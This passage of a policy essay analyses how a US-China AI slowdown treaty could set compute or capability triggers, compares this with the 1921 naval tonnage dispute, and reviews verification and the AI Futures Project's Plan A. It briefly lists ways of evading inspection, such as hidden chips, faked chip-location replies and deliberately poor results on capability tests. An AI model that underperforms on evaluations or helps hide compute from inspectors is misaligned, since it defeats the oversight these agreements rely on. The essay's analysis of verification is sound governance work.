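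Some Chinese developers are pursuing what the *Qiushi* article warned about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A developer with that ambition would want a trigger that bound it as late as possible, even if party leaders preferred an earlier one that also stopped the Americans.

### Counting battleships in 1921

The powers at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 also argued over what to count. The United States proposed that the three largest navies stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and fix their fleets in proportion to existing strength. It offered Japan 60% of the American tonnage, but Japan wanted 70%.

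The answer depended partly on unfinished ships, and the United States had far more of them. The table uses the tonnages that the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, gave in his opening speech. He treated the battleship *Mutsu*, of about 33,800 tons, as unfinished, but Japan insisted it was complete.

| Ships counted | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share of the American total |
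|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, without *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 459,528 | 63% |
| Completed, with *Mutsu* | 728,390 | 493,328 | 68% |
| Completed and unfinished, at full tonnage | 1,346,390 | 748,628 | 56% |

Leaving out unfinished ships brought Japan close to the 70% it wanted, and counting them in full put it below the 60% on offer. The American delegation counted each unfinished ship in proportion to how much of it was built, which gave a result in between. Each side defended the count that favoured it and could describe that count as a plain measure of existing strength.

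The final treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, exactly 60%. Japan accepted this ratio after winning concessions, not because the Americans had persuaded it about how to count. It kept *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed.

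Japan's delegation was divided. Its leader, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan could not afford a building race with the United States when the armed forces already took about half the national budget. The delegation's chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, insisted on 70%. The minister accepted a permanent second place because he expected an unlimited race to leave Japan further behind. A Chinese government could accept a joint halt for the same reason if it expected the compute ratio to keep rising, but not if it expected to catch up.

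At the Washington Naval Conference, each side wanted to measure what it had most of, because a larger count earned it a larger fleet. Under an individual trigger, a larger count brings the obligation sooner, so each side prefers a measure on which it lags. The conference is therefore a poor comparison for an individual trigger and a much closer one for a joint freeze on compute.

Battleships were also easier to count than training runs. They took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could observe, and their power per ton did not increase several times over each year. Even so, the naval powers soon began to compete in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

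## Can a trigger bind both sides at about the same time?

A trigger binds both states on the same day if it is joint or if it sets a proportionally lower threshold for China. Both designs keep China in second place during a halt. In the example below, the other remedies that negotiators could write into an individual trigger leave a head start of at least eight months, and one makes it much longer.

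### One pair of states, nine triggers

Suppose that on the day an agreement takes effect, the largest American training run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest Chinese run is a tenth of that. The largest runs in both countries grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, so Chinese capability lags American capability by eight months. An American system passes a test of research capability in month 12 and a Chinese one in month 20. Each country's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and a trigger based on national totals applies at twice the initial American total.

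The table shows when each trigger would bind each state. The last column gives the American lead in months if the obligation is a complete, open-ended halt. A negative number means China ends up ahead.

| Trigger | Binds US in month | Binds China in month | Head start | Final US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, fixed at 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 | 22 | 17 | −9 |
| Capability test | 12 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Compute, starting at 10²⁷ and falling sixfold a year | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
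| Compute, 10²⁷ for the US and 10²⁶ for China | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Either fixed compute or capability | 5 | 20 | 15 | −7 |
| Both fixed compute and capability | 12 | 22 | 10 | −2 |
| Capability test for runs above 10²⁵ | 12 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| National compute total | 9 | 39 | 30 | −22 |
| Joint, fixed compute | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Rounding makes the head start in the third row look a month too short. All the dates assume that Chinese developers keep improving at the same pace after the Americans stop.

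### Lowering the compute threshold every year

A fixed compute threshold ignores better methods, so negotiators could lower it each year by a factor b. Runs that grow by a factor of g a year then gain on the threshold by a factor of g × b a year, so at a compute ratio of r the head-start formula becomes

head start in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(g × b)

If b equals the true yearly gain in efficiency, this is the formula for the capability lag. The trigger would bind China on the day it caught up, instead of nine months later.

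Negotiators could get most of this benefit with a rough estimate of efficiency. If the true gain were sixfold but they assumed threefold, the head start would be ten months and China would have two months to move ahead. If they assumed tenfold, the trigger would stop China about a month before it caught up.

The choice of b has a larger effect on enforcement. Three years of sixfold annual cuts would lower a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 4.6 × 10²⁴. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find, could finish a training run of that size in two weeks, and 750 chips could do it in six months. Developers could also keep their best methods secret, which would make the official estimate of efficiency too low and the yearly cut too small.

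### A separate threshold for each state

If American runs are ten times as large as Chinese ones, an American threshold ten times as high binds both states in the same month. But negotiators have to agree on the ratio. Let q be the American threshold divided by the Chinese one. The head start is then ln(r ÷ q) ÷ ln(g). With a q of 10, the thresholds would bind the United States five months before China if the true ratio were 20, and five months after China if it were 5. Published estimates of the compute gap differ by more than these two ratios do.

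Negotiators could avoid the ratio by setting each state's threshold at twice its own largest run on the day of signing. If both states' runs grew fivefold a year, both would reach their thresholds in month 5. If Chinese runs grew only threefold, China would reach its threshold in month 8. But each government would have a reason to rush a very large run before signing, or to exaggerate the size of an old one, because a larger baseline would give it a higher threshold.

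A Chinese developer could also move its headquarters to qualify for the American limit. A rule based on who controls the company would make this harder.

The larger obstacle is political. China would be limited to 10²⁶ FLOP, which an American company passed in February 2025. Japan reluctantly accepted 60% of the American tonnage at the naval conference of 1921–22, but under these thresholds China would be allowed a training run 10% the size of the American one.

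### "Either measure" and "both measures"

A trigger that applies when a state meets either threshold binds each state at the earlier of its two dates. In the example, the United States is bound in month 5, when it meets the compute threshold, and China in month 20, when it meets the capability threshold. A trigger that requires both thresholds binds each state at the later date. The United States is then bound in month 12, when it meets the capability threshold, and China in month 22, when it meets the compute threshold.

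Neither an "either" trigger nor a "both" trigger can remove the head start while China trails on both measures. China is eight to 17 months behind on each, so it would be bound eight to 17 months after the United States, whichever rule applies. The length within that range depends on the rule and on when the United States reaches each threshold. If the United States reached both in month 5, the head start would be eight months under an "either" trigger and 17 months under a "both" trigger.

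A well-matched "either" trigger therefore has an advantage over compute alone, since it would stop China when China caught up with the United States. It is also harder to evade, because a developer has to stay below two thresholds. A company could escape a "both" trigger by keeping its runs just under 10²⁷ FLOP and relying on better methods. However, a government that doubts AI will automate research would prefer "both", since larger runs alone would not oblige it to act.

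A trigger that combines two measures can bind both states at about the same time if China leads on one of them. Suppose inspectors test only released models and the American company keeps its system internal for ten months. Its system then passes the test in month 22, two months after the Chinese system. A trigger that required both this test and 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute would bind both states in month 22. But this timing would depend on the company's choice to delay release, and the company could use its system for research during the delay.

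### Compute as a filter for capability tests

An agreement could use compute to decide which models inspectors test, rather than as evidence of automation. Developers would report every run above a low threshold, including runs for internal systems, and the obligations would apply only if the resulting model passed the capability test. The head start would be eight months, as with the capability test alone, but inspectors would also learn of internal systems.

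A filter fails once developers can train a capable model below it. In the example, the first American system to pass takes 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed to match that system falls sixfold each year, the requirement would drop below 10²⁶ in a little under two years and below 10²⁵ in about three. A filter at 10²⁷ would fail after six months, before China's system was ready, and China would escape the obligation until its runs reached that size. Distillation could shorten all these periods. The filter would therefore have to be lowered over time, but setting it at the wrong level would mainly cause too many or too few tests, which is less serious than wrongly stopping a country's research.

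### National totals

A trigger that counted all the AI computing power in a country would cover split runs, experiments and the research that finished models do by inference. It would also lengthen the head start to 30 months, because national totals grow more slowly than the largest runs, so China would need longer to make up a tenfold difference. China could lower its counted total by renting chips abroad, unless the agreement counted rented chips toward the customer's country.

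Slowing the supply of chips would make this worse. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement of its AI slowdown plan, which is discussed below, prefers to restrict computing power heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. If national totals grew only 1.5-fold a year, an individual trigger based on them would bind China more than five and a half years after it bound the United States, so such a plan would need a joint trigger.

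A limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research would apply to both countries from the first day, whatever their size. One policy suggested in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, would require companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research and development. American companies would still have ten times as much computing power for research, and any company could try to count its own automated researchers as customers.

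### What could each side check?

A remedy is useful only if each government can see whether the other has reached the threshold. The table compares the three measures.

| Measure | What inspectors would examine | What they could do now | What a state could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | chips, data centres, records of chip use | count chips on site | scattered chips, mislabelled work |
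| Research speedup | company records, staff | interview staff and read records, with permission | how much is due to AI |
| Research capability | models, run on agreed tests | test models with published parameters | unreported models, deliberately poor results |

Chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Eventually, they could check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

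Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors rerun a sample of it in a facility that both sides trust. The operator also shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The lower the threshold, the more chip-hours inspectors must account for. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 880 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 690 million at ordinary efficiency, so inspectors could rule out such a run by accounting for a little over a fifth of the hours. They would have to account for 92% to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and more than 99% to rule out one of 10²⁵. This calculation covers one site, and a developer could spread a run over several.

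Power use alone probably would not reveal what kind of work the chips are doing, since a state could disguise it. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only enough outside capacity to send text to users, too little for training across many groups.

Export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart note makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which lengthens the head start under an individual compute trigger.

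Inspectors measuring research speedup would depend on records that companies write themselves, and the United Nations report says self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. Interviews and whistleblower protection would help, and Scher and Thiergart consider both likely to be effective. An honest employee could tell inspectors that AI systems run most experiments, but could not say how fast research would have gone without those systems.

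Capability tests raise a different problem, because each government must know that it is testing the right model without getting a chance to steal it. Some Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed environment that accepts only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then check that the parameters match those of the model the company uses. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state, and that the tests are still immature.

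Most of these methods need years of development. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and prototyping the technology with industry.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and usually called Plan A, is the most detailed plan for a US-China slowdown. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries pause large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, then allow new training under a shared ceiling on capability. They raise the ceiling at the same time and the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text.

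A shared ceiling first restricts whichever state is at the ceiling, which in the stylised pair is the United States. If the ceiling rose at a third of the former pace of progress while China continued at full speed, China would close its eight-month gap in 12 months. China would take 16 months if the ceiling rose at half the former pace. Plan A therefore accepts that the follower will catch up. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason for China to agree, since China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

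Plan A also makes catching up easier. Under its "total research transparency", companies would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments, but keep the parameters of finished models secure. The supplement *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* says this would help companies in other countries reach the frontier, and presents that as protection against a concentration of power. It predicts that the leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch would object. Even if the two countries' AI systems were equally good, the United States would still have more computing power to run copies of them, unless the deal also changed the ratio of computing power between the two countries.

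Plan A estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% could still matter for a compute threshold. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so 1.5% would be about 225,000. A state that controlled all of them could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The plan relies on a different claim, that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about this part of the modelling.

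Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. This would reduce the effects of an individual trigger but probably not remove them. Even if China's yearly efficiency gain fell from sixfold to threefold after American companies stopped, China would have seven months to move ahead before a fixed compute threshold applied.

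### Can monitoring keep a state in the bargain?

Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it can't give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. This is Friedman's central criticism in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that the features of Plan A that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to repel Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The last column of the table above shows the same conflict, since every trigger leaves one side with a result that the other would want to change.

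The temptation to leave would also come at different times under the two triggers, and perfect inspection would not remove it in either case. Under the capability trigger, the United States would stop in month 12 with an eight-month lead, which would shrink to one month by month 19. Officials who wanted to save the lead would have to act then. Under a joint trigger, the lead would not shrink, but China might want to leave as soon as it thought it could win a renewed race.

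Plan A tries to deter each side from leaving the deal. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the race resumed, it could go much faster than before. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo's solution, which is to ensure that the data centres built after the deal "get destroyed in case the deal breaks down". Each side could hold a switch that disabled the other's chips. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres where the other could reach them, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia.

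Friedman thinks such exposed sites could encourage a state to seize or destroy them first during a false alarm. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes without threats. If one state's economy depended less on AI chips, that state could threaten to destroy both sides' chips knowing it would lose less.

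One of Plan A's authors replied in the discussion that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without one. The critique had also doubted that China would accept such an intrusive deal if it were only eight months behind. The author conceded that China would have less reason to agree if it expected to catch up, but said the United States would then have more. This is a fair reply about who might sign, but it does not explain why both would stay, since the same shift in their relative positions that led one government to join could lead the other to leave.

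The plan does not assume that the agreement will last. Astral Codex Ten cites the fate of nuclear treaties as a reason to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two. Friedman reports that the plan's authors estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years.

Friedman prefers to start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, including conditional relief from export controls. Such relief would shorten the head start under a compute trigger, but if it reduced the compute ratio from 10 to 3, the United States would give up half its lead in capability. Washington could stop further sales if China broke the agreement, but could not easily take back chips already sold.
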